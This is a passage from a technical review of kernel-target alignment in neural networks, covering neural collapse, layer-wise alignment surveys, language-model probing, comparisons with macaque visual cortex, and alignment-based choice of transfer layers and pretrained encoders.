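The optimiser matters as well. Many large models are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight and largely ignores the overall size of the gradient. In an appendix, the 2024 study argues that Adam leaves the flat region almost immediately, so silent alignment does not occur. Yet the 2021 paper reports signs of it in two-class image networks trained with Adam, including a deep convolutional one trained on 100 whitened photographs. The 2024 argument relies on a model with a single weight. This model can show that the flat period is short, but its kernel has no other direction to turn towards, so it cannot rule out that the kernel aligns before that period ends in larger networks. Whether silent alignment occurs under Adam therefore remains unsettled.

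### The layer hierarchy and neural collapse

Alignment rises more in some layers than in others. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* reports tangent-kernel alignment separately for each layer's weights in a 19-layer convolutional network. Several intermediate layers exceeded 0.5, while the top layers scored lower, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

Lou and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the product of two kernels. In a network with random weights, each layer blurs the differences between inputs a little, until the kernel takes nearly the same value for every pair. The activation kernel has passed through all the layers below, and the gradient kernel through all the layers above. In a very wide plain network with L layers, what remains of the differences at layer l is of order l⁻² for the activations and (l/L)³ for the gradients.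 Setting the two equal gives l⁵ = L³, so the layer at which neither kernel is much worse than the other lies at a depth of order

l = L^(3/5).

They conjectured that alignment peaks there. In plain networks of varying depth, trained on digits, clothing and photographs, the depth of the peak grew at about this rate, so a network ten times as deep has its peak only about four times as deep. The exponent does not determine the peak's position, which varied with the learning rate, batch size and architecture. In an 18-layer residual network, the peak was close to the output. So far, only a plausible argument explains why balance before training should lead to high alignment afterwards.

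The last hidden layer may represent the classes well even when alignment peaks in the middle of the network. With n inputs and C outputs, the tangent kernel's Gram matrix has one row for each input-output pair, or nC rows. The output weights contribute C copies of the last hidden layer's Gram matrix along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the target's pattern extends across the whole matrix. For C equally common classes, the centred alignment of the output weights' contribution therefore cannot exceed 1/√(C(C − 1)), which is 0.105 for ten classes, even if the last hidden layer's own alignment is perfect.

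With long training, the last hidden layer can reach almost perfect alignment through a process that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 as neural collapse. When training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the activations of each class contract towards a single point, and the class means become equally distant from one another. This is the arrangement that gives a centred alignment of 1 when there are several classes. If the C classes are equally common, the centred linear kernel is q for two inputs of the same class and −q/(C − 1) for two inputs of different classes, which is the centred target kernel up to scale.

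A simplified model makes this plausible. Suppose the earlier layers are so flexible that they can produce any activation vector h for any input, and that training penalises the length of h. For one output and a label y of +1 or −1, the best h minimises (w·h − y)² + μ‖h‖², where μ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is

h = y w / (‖w‖² + μ).

Under neural collapse, every training example of a class receives the same vector and the two classes receive opposite vectors, so the Gram matrix is a multiple of yyᵀ. This calculation does not use the inputs, so it gives the same result for random labels. Neural collapse on the training inputs shows that the network has fitted their labels, but it is not evidence that new inputs will fall into the same clusters.

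### Networks trained on partly random labels

Real networks treat patterns and noise differently as they approach a perfect fit. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, researchers trained the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs after replacing varying shares of the training labels with random ones. During training, they measured the centred alignment of the tangent kernel on batches of 100 training images and 100 test images. The test labels were all correct.

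With many random labels, test accuracy first rose and then fell as the network began to memorise them. While accuracy was rising, alignment was much higher on the test images than on the training images. Part of this gap is automatic, because a kernel that reflects only the real classes cannot match random labels. If half of the training labels are random, such a kernel's alignment should be about four times as high with the correct labels as with the training labels. One would therefore expect this gap in a network that has learned real patterns but not yet the noise. Each layer's alignment tended to peak at about the same time as test accuracy.

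The kernel's eigenvalues changed at the same time. Its effective rank, a measure of how many components share the kernel's total variation, fell below 20 percent of its initial value when half of the labels were random, and below 10 percent when none were. With heavy label noise, the effective rank began to rise again once the network started to overfit, which suggests that memorising individual images takes many more components than learning the classes.

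In another experiment, the researchers mixed 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits with 1,000 difficult examples, either digits with random labels or Japanese characters, and measured the alignment on each group separately. In both cases the alignment rose faster and higher on the ordinary digits. On the Japanese characters, which do contain patterns, it also increased later in training.

These measurements concern the tangent kernel, and small batches make them noisy, but they fit well with Shan and Bordelon's result for random labels. A network aligns with noise if nothing else is available, but it aligns with regular patterns first.

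### Why alignment lowers error when the kernel is fixed

Alignment should help a predictor with a fixed kernel because gradient descent on the squared error learns components with larger eigenvalues faster. The remaining error along component i shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate, λ_i is the component's eigenvalue and t is time. In the linear kernel of the four photographs, the brightness component has four times the eigenvalue of the species component. When a predictor of brightness has reduced its error to 1 percent of its initial value, a predictor of species still has 32 percent of its error left.

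The same order determines how many examples a predictor needs. Canatar and colleagues studied task-model alignment, the match between a target and a kernel's leading components. They derived that a kernel predictor trained on n examples with noise-free labels typically misses a fraction κ/(κ + nμ_i) of component i. Here μ_i is the component's eigenvalue for the whole population of inputs, and κ is the same for all components and falls as n grows. If κ = 1 and n = 100, the predictor misses 9 percent of a component with μ_i = 0.1 but half of one with μ_i = 0.01. A target with high cumulative power therefore needs fewer examples.

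Alignment also seems to speed up training. Shan and Bordelon found that a network with two hidden layers fitted its training digits much faster than a predictor that kept the network's initial tangent kernel. The network was still faster when they scaled the fixed kernel up to the size of the network's final kernel, so the change in the kernel's direction must have contributed.

### Why the result does not carry over to the network itself

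These results do not establish that a hidden layer's alignment predicts the network's own test error. Kernel regression assumes a fixed kernel, but a hidden layer's kernel depends on the training labels and can align perfectly with them even when they are random.

Measuring on new inputs removes this problem but leaves another. All the network's layers learn together, unlike a regression fitted to the frozen activations of a hidden layer, so the layers above an intermediate layer can extract information that is not yet prominent there. A low score at an intermediate layer may only mean that later layers extract this information.

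Results for fixed kernels also do not give the number of examples a trained network needs. Takakura and Suzuki proved that their two-layer network can learn a certain class of functions of d inputs from about d log d examples. For any fixed whole number m, any method with a fixed kernel needs at least on the order of dᵐ examples for some functions in the class. The network does better because it uses the same examples to find a suitable kernel. A formula that starts from the finished hidden layer treats this kernel as given, so it leaves out finding the kernel, which is the hardest part of the learning.

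Silent alignment is a partial exception. If the tangent kernel reaches its final direction before the loss falls, the trained network is close to a kernel regression, as Atanasov and colleagues proved for small initial weights. But that regression uses the final tangent kernel, in which the last hidden layer contributes only one term. In their ReLU networks, the network matched the regression less closely as the inputs became less white.

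The theory applies directly when someone freezes a hidden layer and trains a new linear predictor on it with fresh labelled examples, because the layer's kernel is then fixed and independent of the new labels.

### Spectral position and the size of the model

Recent work follows the error that remains during training, where earlier studies followed the labels. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, defined the spectral position of a network as

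χ = Σ_i γ_i² λ_i / Σ_j λ_j,

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel and γ_i² is the share of the current loss gradient, taken with respect to the outputs, that lies along component i. This is an uncentred alignment score with the nuclear norm in the denominator and the loss gradient in place of the labels. It equals the usual Frobenius score for that gradient multiplied by ‖K‖/Σλ_i, so it also reflects how concentrated the eigenvalues are.

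χ depends on the remaining error, so it falls as the predictor learns. Suppose a target depends equally on brightness and species, and the predictor has the linear kernel of the four photographs, whose brightness and species components hold 80 and 20 percent of the total. At first the error is split equally between the two components, and χ is 0.5. Once the predictor has learned the brightness part, only the species part remains, and χ falls to 0.2.

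Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 to 134 million parameters on short stories, and similar models to predict the next pixel of an image. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in smaller models and fell further in larger ones, which also reached a lower loss. They suggest that larger models can keep learning from components with very small eigenvalues. Using vision transformers, they checked that this pattern across model sizes was not due alone to wider networks changing their hidden layers by different amounts. They have not yet intervened on spectral position directly, so it is unclear whether a lower value helps reduce the loss or only accompanies its decline.

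In one experiment, they froze all the layers below the output and trained only the output weights, so the tangent kernel consisted only of the last hidden layer's kernel. For every model size and both kinds of data, output weights trained on pretrained layers ended at a lower spectral position than those trained on random layers. The pretrained layers let learning proceed further into the small components. A falling spectral position is therefore compatible with rising alignment with the labels, because the parts of the target that the leading components capture disappear from the error first.

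Spectral position also takes much less compute than tangent-kernel alignment. For a language model, the full Gram matrix has a row for every possible next token at every position in every text, which can amount to more than 100 million rows. Spectral position needs only the sizes of a few gradients, and measuring it during training less than doubled the total compute.

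## Surveys of trained networks: alignment across layers and its relation to accuracy

Theory gives reasons why training should raise a hidden layer's alignment with the labels, but it does not say whether better-aligned networks make fewer mistakes on new inputs. Canatar and Pehlevan examined this by training 48 image classifiers under different settings and scoring ten layers of each. Every network had 11 convolutional layers and learned to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, minimising the squared error over 5,000 passes through the training images. The runs covered every combination of five settings:

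- with or without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it
- with or without data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images
- with or without momentum, which adds part of the earlier updates to each new one
- a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.5
- batches of 512, 2,048 or 4,096 images.

Canatar and Pehlevan kept the 36 runs that classified more than 95 percent of the training images correctly. Test accuracy still ranged from 58.2 to 94.7 percent. The cutoff removed all eight runs that combined the smallest batches with the lower learning rate, and all four that combined the largest batches with momentum and the higher learning rate. All remaining runs with the smallest batches used the higher learning rate, so the survey cannot fully separate the effects of batch size and learning rate.

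### From the pixels towards the labels

Canatar and Pehlevan computed the centred alignment of each layer's linear kernel with the target kernel YYᵀ and with the linear kernel of the raw input pixels. Alignment with the target rose with depth on both training and test images. Alignment with the input, which they plotted for the training images, fell with depth. This pattern held across settings, and the more accurate networks generally had lower input alignment at every layer.

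The fall in input alignment is partly a consequence of the rise in target alignment. Alignment scores are cosines, so a layer's kernel cannot be close to two kernels that are far from each other. For example, if the pixels have an alignment of 0.1 with the labels, a layer with a target alignment of 0.95 can have an input alignment of at most 0.41.

The rise agrees with what Montavon and colleagues mostly found in much smaller networks in 2010 and 2011. The survey extends their finding to deeper networks and a wider range of settings.

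### Correlations with test accuracy

Across the 36 runs, the last hidden layer's alignment on training images had a correlation of only 0.53 with test accuracy. On test images, the correlation was 0.85. Averaging the alignment over all ten layers raised the correlations to 0.83 on training images and 0.92 on test images.

The figure of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because alignment and accuracy on the same test images measure nearly the same thing at the last hidden layer. Suppose this layer puts every test image at one of ten equally spaced points, one for each class, and puts a fraction e of the images at a wrong point, spread evenly over classes. The centred alignment is then

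A = (1 − 10e/9)².

A network with 75.2 percent accuracy would score 0.52, and one with 94.7 percent would score 0.89. Real layers deviate from this arrangement, but the closer they come to it, the less information the score provides beyond the accuracy.

The settings also explain much of the correlation.

| Setting | Correlation with test accuracy | Correlation with last-layer alignment, test images | Correlation with last-layer alignment, training images |
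|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Batch size | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| Skip connections | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Alignment on training images mostly reflects whether a network was trained with momentum, while accuracy depends more on augmentation. The ten least accurate networks were trained with neither, and the eight most accurate were trained with both.

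Augmentation and momentum vary independently across the 36 runs, so their squared correlations can be added. Together they account for 85 percent of the variance in test accuracy and 96 percent of the variance in the last layer's test alignment. Controlling for both settings lowers the correlation between test alignment and accuracy from 0.85 to about 0.7. The correlation between training alignment and accuracy falls from 0.53 to about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. Among networks that share these two settings, there is therefore no sign that higher alignment on the training images goes with better accuracy.

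Canatar and Pehlevan did not report how the average over layers correlates with each setting, so the 0.92 cannot be adjusted in the same way. They chose the average after studying three of the networks in detail, then tested it on the same 36 runs. The average may work fairly well even on training images because memorisation affects the early layers less, but it needs testing on networks that differ in other ways and on several runs of each setting.

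### A well-aligned network with 75.2 percent accuracy

Canatar and Pehlevan compared the least and most accurate networks in the survey with a third network. The third network's alignment with the training labels was nearly 1 in both of its last two layers, but it classified only 75.2 percent of the test images correctly. All three networks classified the training images perfectly. For layers 9 and 10, which have 512 and 256 units, Canatar and Pehlevan plotted the eigenvalues and the cumulative power of the labels on the training images.

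| Test accuracy | Eigenvalues of layer 9 | Eigenvalues of layer 10 | Where the label energy lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.2% | many large ones | many large ones | first ten components in layer 10, widely spread in layer 9 |
| 75.2% | many, with a few somewhat larger | about ten large ones | first ten components in both layers |
| 94.7% | about ten large ones | about ten large ones | first ten components in both layers |

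In the 75.2 percent network, the labels lie in the leading components of both layers, just as in the best network. But unlike the best network, it still has a long tail of smaller components in layer 9 that vary between images for reasons other than class. These components barely lower the alignment score, because the score's denominator squares the eigenvalues. If nine components had an eigenvalue of 1 and matched the classes, and 500 others had an eigenvalue of 0.02, the alignment would be 0.99 even though the small components held more than half of the variance.

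This tail shows that the two networks are organised differently one layer below the top, but it is weak evidence for why one makes almost five times as many errors as the other. The comparison involves only three networks, and the plots show images whose labels all three had already learned. Plotting cumulative power on test images would show whether the labels of new photographs also lie in the leading components. Augmentation is a simpler possible cause, since the best network had it and none of the 16 least accurate networks did, including the less accurate network compared here.

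A network's output is not the prediction of a kernel regression on its last hidden layer, so Canatar and Pehlevan also measured the tangent kernel. They used a plain network with four hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. The tangent kernel's alignment with the training labels approached 1. The ceiling of 0.105 on the output weights' contribution does not apply, because they averaged the kernel over the ten outputs. The kernel of the last hidden layer dominated this average, so the result is only weak evidence about the earlier layers.

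### Other depths, widths and optimisers

The 36 networks share one basic design and one data set. Imani, Hu and White covered a wider range of smaller networks in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, using a different measure. They scaled the activations so that no input's vector was longer than 1, then computed the singular values of the activation matrix, which are the square roots of the linear kernel's eigenvalues. For each threshold τ, they summed the label energy on all components with a singular value of at least τ. A layer is well aligned if this sum stays high as τ increases.

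This curve resembles cumulative power, but it cuts off components by size instead of rank. In the four-photograph example, the species label lies on a component with a singular value of 0.89 after scaling. Dividing the species unit by ten lowers that value to 0.10, so the sum drops to zero at a much lower threshold, while the error curve e(d) stays the same.

Imani and colleagues trained plain networks on three tasks: distinguishing two kinds of CIFAR-10 photograph, distinguishing two handwritten digits, and predicting the position of a slice in a medical scan. They varied depth, width, optimiser, activation function and batch size. In every case, training raised the alignment of the last hidden layer above that of both the raw input and the same layer before training, on training and test data alike. Alignment rose even in networks without nonlinear functions, where the improvement must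 come from enlarging directions that already carried information about the label.

Deeper networks did not consistently have higher alignment in the last hidden layer. Imani and colleagues suggested that this was because their networks lacked the skip connections and normalisation that make deep networks easier to train. The result does not contradict Shan and Bordelon, whose prediction about depth concerns the tangent kernel.

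In networks with three hidden layers, trained on the digits and the scans, each layer was better aligned than the one before it, as expected. Before training, the order was reversed, much as in the plain networks of 2010, so the rise comes from training, not the architecture. However, training a network on shuffled digit labels also aligned its last hidden layer with those labels, as in other experiments with random labels.

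### One component per class

A high alignment score requires the layer to have few large components and the labels to lie along them. In *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024) measured these two properties separately for the last hidden layer. They computed the layer's components from training images, then used test images to find what share of the network's output, and what share of the correct labelling, lay along each one. The output is a weighted sum of the components, so its shares show directly which ones the network uses. To count the components in use, they took the exponential of the entropy of the output's shares, which gives k when k components have equal shares.

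| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Components used by the output | Effective number of components in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Plain network, 4 layers | 34.6 | 129.9 |

The residual network uses about as many components as there are classes, which Nam and colleagues call the minimum-feature regime. Their test for this regime requires a centred alignment above 0.9 between the layer's kernel and an ideal kernel built from the network's own outputs. The arrangement resembles neural collapse but appears far sooner. The residual network passed the test after 5 epochs, while its test accuracy continued to improve considerably until training ended at 200 epochs.

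The plain network remained outside this regime. Its components were also worse, with the first ten capturing less than a quarter of the correct labelling and all 512 capturing less than half. Architecture alone does not explain this, since a plain network trained on handwritten digits reached the regime within a few passes. The amount of data matters too. The residual network entered the regime somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 training images, and around the same point its test error began to fall faster with each increase in data. Nam and colleagues left open whether one change caused the other.

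In most of their comparisons, networks in the minimum-feature regime were more accurate than those outside it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a residual network with too low a learning rate stayed outside that regime and had the worst accuracy of the three learning rates shown. So did a 16-layer convolutional network without batch normalisation, which rescales the activations during training.

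But there were clear exceptions. Residual networks trained with 10 percent or all of the labels randomised also ended up with one component per class, although their test accuracy fell as the share of random labels grew. In another case, Nam and colleagues changed only the stride of the first convolution (the number of pixels its filters move at each step). The network with a stride of 2 fitted the minimum-feature description more closely than the one with a stride of 1, but it was markedly less accurate, and its first ten components captured less of the correct labelling on test images.

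These cases help explain the weak correlation that Canatar and Pehlevan found on training images. A network can reduce its last hidden layer to one component per class even if those components don't sort new images correctly.

The number of components also depends on how the labels are coded. Nam and colleagues trained a residual network to output a digit's value as a single number, so that an output of 6.8 counts as a 7. Apart from a constant component, the network used only one component, whereas ten separate classes would need nine. Alignment with the multi-class target kernel is low when classes are arranged along a line, so it would be low for this network even though its last hidden layer is as simple as the task allows.

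### The depth profile in transformers and language models

More recent image classifiers show the same rise with depth when the labels are the ones they trained on. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained networks with six wide hidden layers on four image data sets, with ten random starts each. The ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them decreased with depth, and it decreased at every layer as training continued. However, the paper's own topological measure of variability within classes increased in the last layers late in training, so a lower ratio does not mean that a class becomes simpler in every respect. All of these measurements used the training images.

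Alignment may not rise with depth when the labels come from a task the network has not learned. Imani and colleagues trained a network on a rule of the form "if X is above 0.5, output Y, otherwise Z", then tested its three hidden layers on a second rule that used the same variables in different roles. Alignment rose with depth for the first rule but not for the second. Studies of language models usually involve a similar mismatch, because the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and researchers ask how its layers represent something else, such as the sentiment of a review.

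The rise does hold for the next token itself. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how well each layer's activations predict that token and found that every layer improves the prediction by roughly the same factor. This was true of transformers and of two other designs, RWKV and Mamba. But this steady improvement does not bring language models close to perfect alignment. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) covers 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In almost every model, 79 to 91 percent of the variance came from differences between contexts in which the same token appeared, and this share hardly depended on model size. A language model has to keep this information about context to predict well, whereas an image classifier can discard most differences between two cats.

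For other labels, the best layer usually comes before the last. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three language models on a range of text tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the final one, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained probes on the layers of 25 text models with 13 data sets. On classification tasks, 42.2 percent of the runs peaked in the first third of the network. The last layer was best in only 23.5 percent of 383 comparisons on encoder models, which read a whole text at once. Always choosing the best layer would have added three percentage points on average. This gain is modest, so performance must often vary fairly little between layers near the peak.

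Both patterns can occur in the same model. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) repeated an analysis from *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) on film reviews, news topics and types of question. A linear probe separated the classes most accurately in the early to middle layers, but the activations pointed towards the correct label's output vector only in the final layers. The model uses this vector to score the label as the next token.

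*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) finds that linearly recoverable information about the current task peaks at 41 to 71 percent of the depth of pretrained models, and suggests a similar explanation. The later layers probably still contain this information, but in a form suited to predicting the next token, and a linear projection no longer recovers it.

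Accuracy does not always peak in the middle layers. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) used probes to tell whether a prompt asked for sentiment analysis, arithmetic or an answer to a question. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle of a compressed version of GPT-2, but in the larger GPT-2 Medium it rose sharply after the midpoint and levelled off in the last layers. The middle peak is also not limited to text. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) fitted linear predictors of class labels to the layers of pretrained text, vision and other models, and found that useful information did not increase steadily with depth. The target therefore seems to matter more than whether the network is a transformer.

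Most of this evidence comes from probes, and kernel-target alignment could change across layers differently from probe accuracy. If an early layer encodes sentiment in a low-variance direction and later layers enlarge it, alignment with the sentiment labels could keep rising after probe accuracy has peaked. If later layers instead enlarge directions used to predict the next token, that alignment could fall while the probe remains accurate.

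Fine-tuning trains a language model on the labels, much as image classifiers are trained. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), kernel-target alignment rose as a small version of BERT was fine-tuned on 1,024 film reviews. The paper measured alignment for the tangent kernel of the whole network, so the result does not show which layers changed.

A language model also has a separate activation vector for each token, and the profile depends on how one combines these vectors. In the survey of 25 models, 61.1 percent of the runs that averaged over all tokens peaked early, while 66.8 percent of those that used a single summary token peaked late. The choice also affects alignment scores. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* compared the final layer of a 14-billion-parameter model with a kernel built from images, using captions of those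 images as prompts. The centred alignment was 0.184 when the researchers averaged over the prompt's tokens and 0.410 when they averaged over the tokens the model generated in response.

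## Applied studies: visual cortex, transfer learning, pretrained encoders and transformers

The error curve of Montavon and colleagues can be computed from one vector per input, whether the vectors come from an artificial network or a brain. In *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013) used the curve to test whether any computer vision system arranged images by category as well as a monkey's brain does.

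### Monkey cortex and image networks

The recordings came from two macaques with electrodes in V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), a middle and a late stage of the pathway that handles object recognition. The electrodes covered 128 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, each picking up several neurons at once. The animals saw each image for a tenth of a second. A site's activation was its spike count shortly afterwards, minus the background rate and averaged over 28 to 51 repetitions.

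The images showed computer-rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds. The 49 objects came from seven categories, such as cars, faces and tables, with seven objects in each. In the low-variation set (490 images), every object had a fixed position, size and orientation. All three varied in the medium- and high-variation sets (1,960 images each). In the high-variation set, an object could appear almost anywhere, at very different sizes and angles.

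Cadieu and colleagues summarised each error curve by the area under 1 − e(d), with d as a share of all components. If a representation is unrelated to the categories, each component removes about the same share of the error, and the area is close to 0.5.

| Representation | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
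| Simple model of early visual cortex | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Best of about 500 three-layer networks | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues' network (2012) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The systems score similarly on the low-variation set. On the high-variation set, the simple model is near chance, and the area rises from V4 to IT, much as it does between layers of a trained network. The last row shows the final hidden layer of a deep convolutional network trained on millions of labelled photographs. It scored above IT, a result that Cadieu and colleagues called a major milestone.

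That ranking was unfair because the network contributed 4,096 noiseless features and the cortex 168 noisy sites. When Cadieu and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of sites, IT reached 0.75 on the high-variation images, matching the network, and 0.91 on the medium-variation ones, well above it. They fitted and evaluated the extrapolation curves on the same images.

Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, dealt with all three problems, using 1,960 images with high variation. They fitted a kernel regression with a penalty on complexity and varied the penalty, instead of cutting off the components at d. They measured the error on each image with a model fitted to all the others, and reported precision on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction). To match the recordings, they used 80 sites from each brain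 area and 80 features from each network. They also added noise to the features, whose variance increased with the size of the response, as it does in neurons.

The corrections lowered the highest precision of any network from above 0.5 to no more than 0.35. The 2012 network now fell below IT, although it still beat V4. Only Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 network matched IT. Older models inspired by the visual system stayed near chance. The ranking was stable between 10 and 160 sites, and a linear classifier tested on held-out images produced a similar ranking.

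The claim that the networks rival IT applies to a particular sample of IT, because the comparison depended on the type of recording. When Cadieu and colleagues matched the networks to 40 single neurons isolated in IT, the 2012 network did slightly better than IT and the 2013 network did clearly better. Sites that pool several neurons carried more category information than single neurons did, perhaps because pooling averages out noise.

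Two representations can also have equal scores without being alike. The 2013 network left more than 40 percent of the non-noise variance in IT responses unexplained. V4 predicted the IT responses about as well as the networks did, even though the categories were much harder to read from V4. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), however, compared a wider range of 37 models with human and monkey IT in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, and found that models that categorised better tended to be more similar to IT.

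Results like these encouraged neuroscientists to model IT by training a network only to categorise objects and then using its last hidden layer to predict neural responses. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* (2020) raises the problem that the object representation in such a network is not unique. Braun, Grant and Saxe later analysed a similar non-uniqueness in linear networks.

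Most of this work uses the score to describe representations, not to predict anything. The exception is a 2013 search over three-layer networks, in which Cadieu and colleagues picked the winner by its area on a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. Across the candidates, the area on those images had a correlation of 0.64 with the area on the medium test set and 0.58 with the area on the high one. So the score carried over to new objects reasonably well, but they compared it only with the same score on other images.

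### Deciding how many layers to transfer

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on a source task for a different target task. Usually one keeps the early layers fixed and retrains the rest, which means deciding how many to keep. Alignment looks well suited to this decision, since one can measure each layer's alignment with the target labels before retraining anything.

Lo, Hsu and Hsieh (2026), in *Quantum-to-Quantum Transfer Learning Exhibits Improved Robustness in Low-Data Regimes*, computed such scores for small classical networks and for quantum networks simulated on an ordinary processor. A hidden layer of a quantum network represents an input as a quantum state, and the kernel is the squared overlap between two states. For the classical networks, the kernel is the squared cosine between two activation vectors.

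Lo and colleagues studied seven transfer tasks, such as moving from distinguishing the digits 1 and 2 to distinguishing 0 and 8. They compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and trained every network on 12,000 examples of its source task. They then measured the centred alignment of each network's layers with the target labels on 400 images. Separately, they retrained the networks on either 12,000 or 40 target examples.

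On average, alignment was highest for the encoded input and generally fell as more source-trained layers were kept. It fell more gradually in the quantum networks at intermediate depths. Those networks also lost less accuracy when the target data shrank to 40 examples. Lo and colleagues see a "possible connection" between the two findings, but caution that the two network families differ in architecture and kernel. They did not correlate the alignment scores with accuracy after retraining, so the study does not show whether the score predicted performance.

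Their accuracy tables allow a crude check of the alignment scores. For the four-layer networks, retraining every layer gave the best accuracy in 42 of the 70 combinations of task, network and amount of data, and keeping only the first layer was best in another 21. This pattern is consistent with the alignment scores, but retraining more layers also gives a network more adjustable parameters, which could produce the same pattern. The published alignment scores are averages over the seven tasks, so one cannot check them case by case.

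The stability of the quantum networks is also less impressive next to the strongest baseline, a classical network with over a hundred times as many parameters. The classical network was the most accurate in all 14 combinations of task and depth with 12,000 examples, though a quantum network was the most accurate in seven of them with 40. In 18 of the 42 combinations of task, depth and type of quantum network, the best accuracy was higher with 40 examples than with 12,000 (89.75 against 81.06 percent in one case). Some of the apparent robustness therefore probably comes from poor training on the large set.

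### Choosing pretrained encoders

*When More Foundation Models Means Less* tests alignment more strictly, using it to choose among encoders, which are pretrained networks whose activations serve as features for a new task. Combining more encoders does not always improve accuracy. With ten labelled images per class, a traffic-sign classifier reached 61 percent accuracy with one encoder, 52 percent with two, and 53 percent with all six.

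The selection method starts from the fact that joining activation vectors end to end adds their linear kernels. For a set S of encoders with centred kernels K_s and a centred target kernel T, the joint alignment is

A(S) = Σ_s ⟨K_s, T⟩ / (‖T‖ √(Σ_s Σ_t ⟨K_s, K_t⟩)),

where s and t both run over the set. The numerator adds up each encoder's relevance to the labels. The denominator contains the size of each kernel and the overlap between every pair, so an encoder that repeats what others already provide raises it.

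Let K_S be the joint kernel of the encoders chosen so far, with relevance R = ⟨K_S, T⟩ and squared length B = ‖K_S‖². A candidate with kernel K_m has relevance r = ⟨K_m, T⟩, overlap h = ⟨K_m, K_S⟩ and squared length q = ‖K_m‖². Adding it raises the alignment exactly when

r > R (√(1 + (2h + q)/B) − 1).

If the candidate is small compared with the existing set, the gain is approximately proportional to

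r − (R/2B)(2h + q).

This is relevance minus a penalty for redundancy and size. Older feature selection methods make a similar trade-off with a weight fixed in advance, whereas here the encoders already chosen determine the weight, R/2B.

The four photographs show how the terms work. Suppose the first encoder is the layer with a brightness signal of 2 and a species signal of 1.

| Encoder added to the first | Joint alignment with species |
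|---|---|
| None | 0.243 |
| An exact copy | 0.243 |
| One unit for species | 0.447 |
| One unit for the grouping (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.236 |

Adding the copy doubles both the relevance and the length of the kernel, so the alignment does not change. The last candidate does not overlap with the first encoder, so a method based only on diversity would select it, even though it is unrelated to species.

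The experiments used ten image encoders (15 in one condition) and five data sets covering everyday objects, pets, textures, traffic signs and the country where a photograph was taken. Each method ordered the encoders. The researchers then trained a classifier on the first encoder, then on the first two, and so on, and averaged the resulting accuracies.

| Method of ordering | 16 images per class | 8 images per class, 15 encoders | All training data |
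|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 63.1% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Random | 63.0% | 60.3% | 72.3% |
| Diversity | 63.3% | 60.1% | 72.1% |
| Determinantal point process | 65.2% | 62.1% | 73.5% |
| Coverage of the pool | 66.1% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Alignment | 66.9% | 64.8% | 74.8% |

The determinantal point process is a more refined way to choose a varied set, and the coverage method is meant to pick encoders that together represent the whole pool. Alignment beats the fixed order by 3.3 to 5.8 points, but it beats coverage by only 0.8 to 1.3.

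The paper's label for the fixed order, "Fuse-All", is misleading because every ordering ends with the full pool. These averages therefore do not compare a selected set with all the encoders together. In a separate test that did, using 16 images per class, the selected encoders averaged 83.5 percent accuracy on textures, flowers and traffic signs, against 79.7 percent for the full pool. Nearly all of the difference came from traffic signs, where the selected encoders reached 72.1 percent and the full pool 61.6 percent.

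This tests prediction, because the researchers computed the scores before training any classifier and then judged them by the classifiers' accuracy. But none of the competing methods in the table uses the labels, so the results show that labels help in choosing encoders, not that alignment uses them better than, for example, the accuracy of a linear probe on each encoder would.

The researchers also did not test whether the score can be used to choose how many encoders to use. They identified the best number afterwards from the accuracies. In image retrieval, using all ten encoders gave the best performance on two of three data sets.

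They also tried the method on six language models, using 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two standard tests. On one test, the alignment ordering reached 75 percent accuracy with two models, and the best result from any other ordering was 72 percent. On the other test, it tied with a fixed order at 91 percent. They measured accuracy on only 100 held-out questions per test, which gives a standard error of about four points on the first test, so these results are weak evidence for or against the method.

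### Distances and difficulty as targets

The target kernel can be any table of similarities between the inputs, not just one derived from class labels, as long as there is reason to expect the layer to reflect it.

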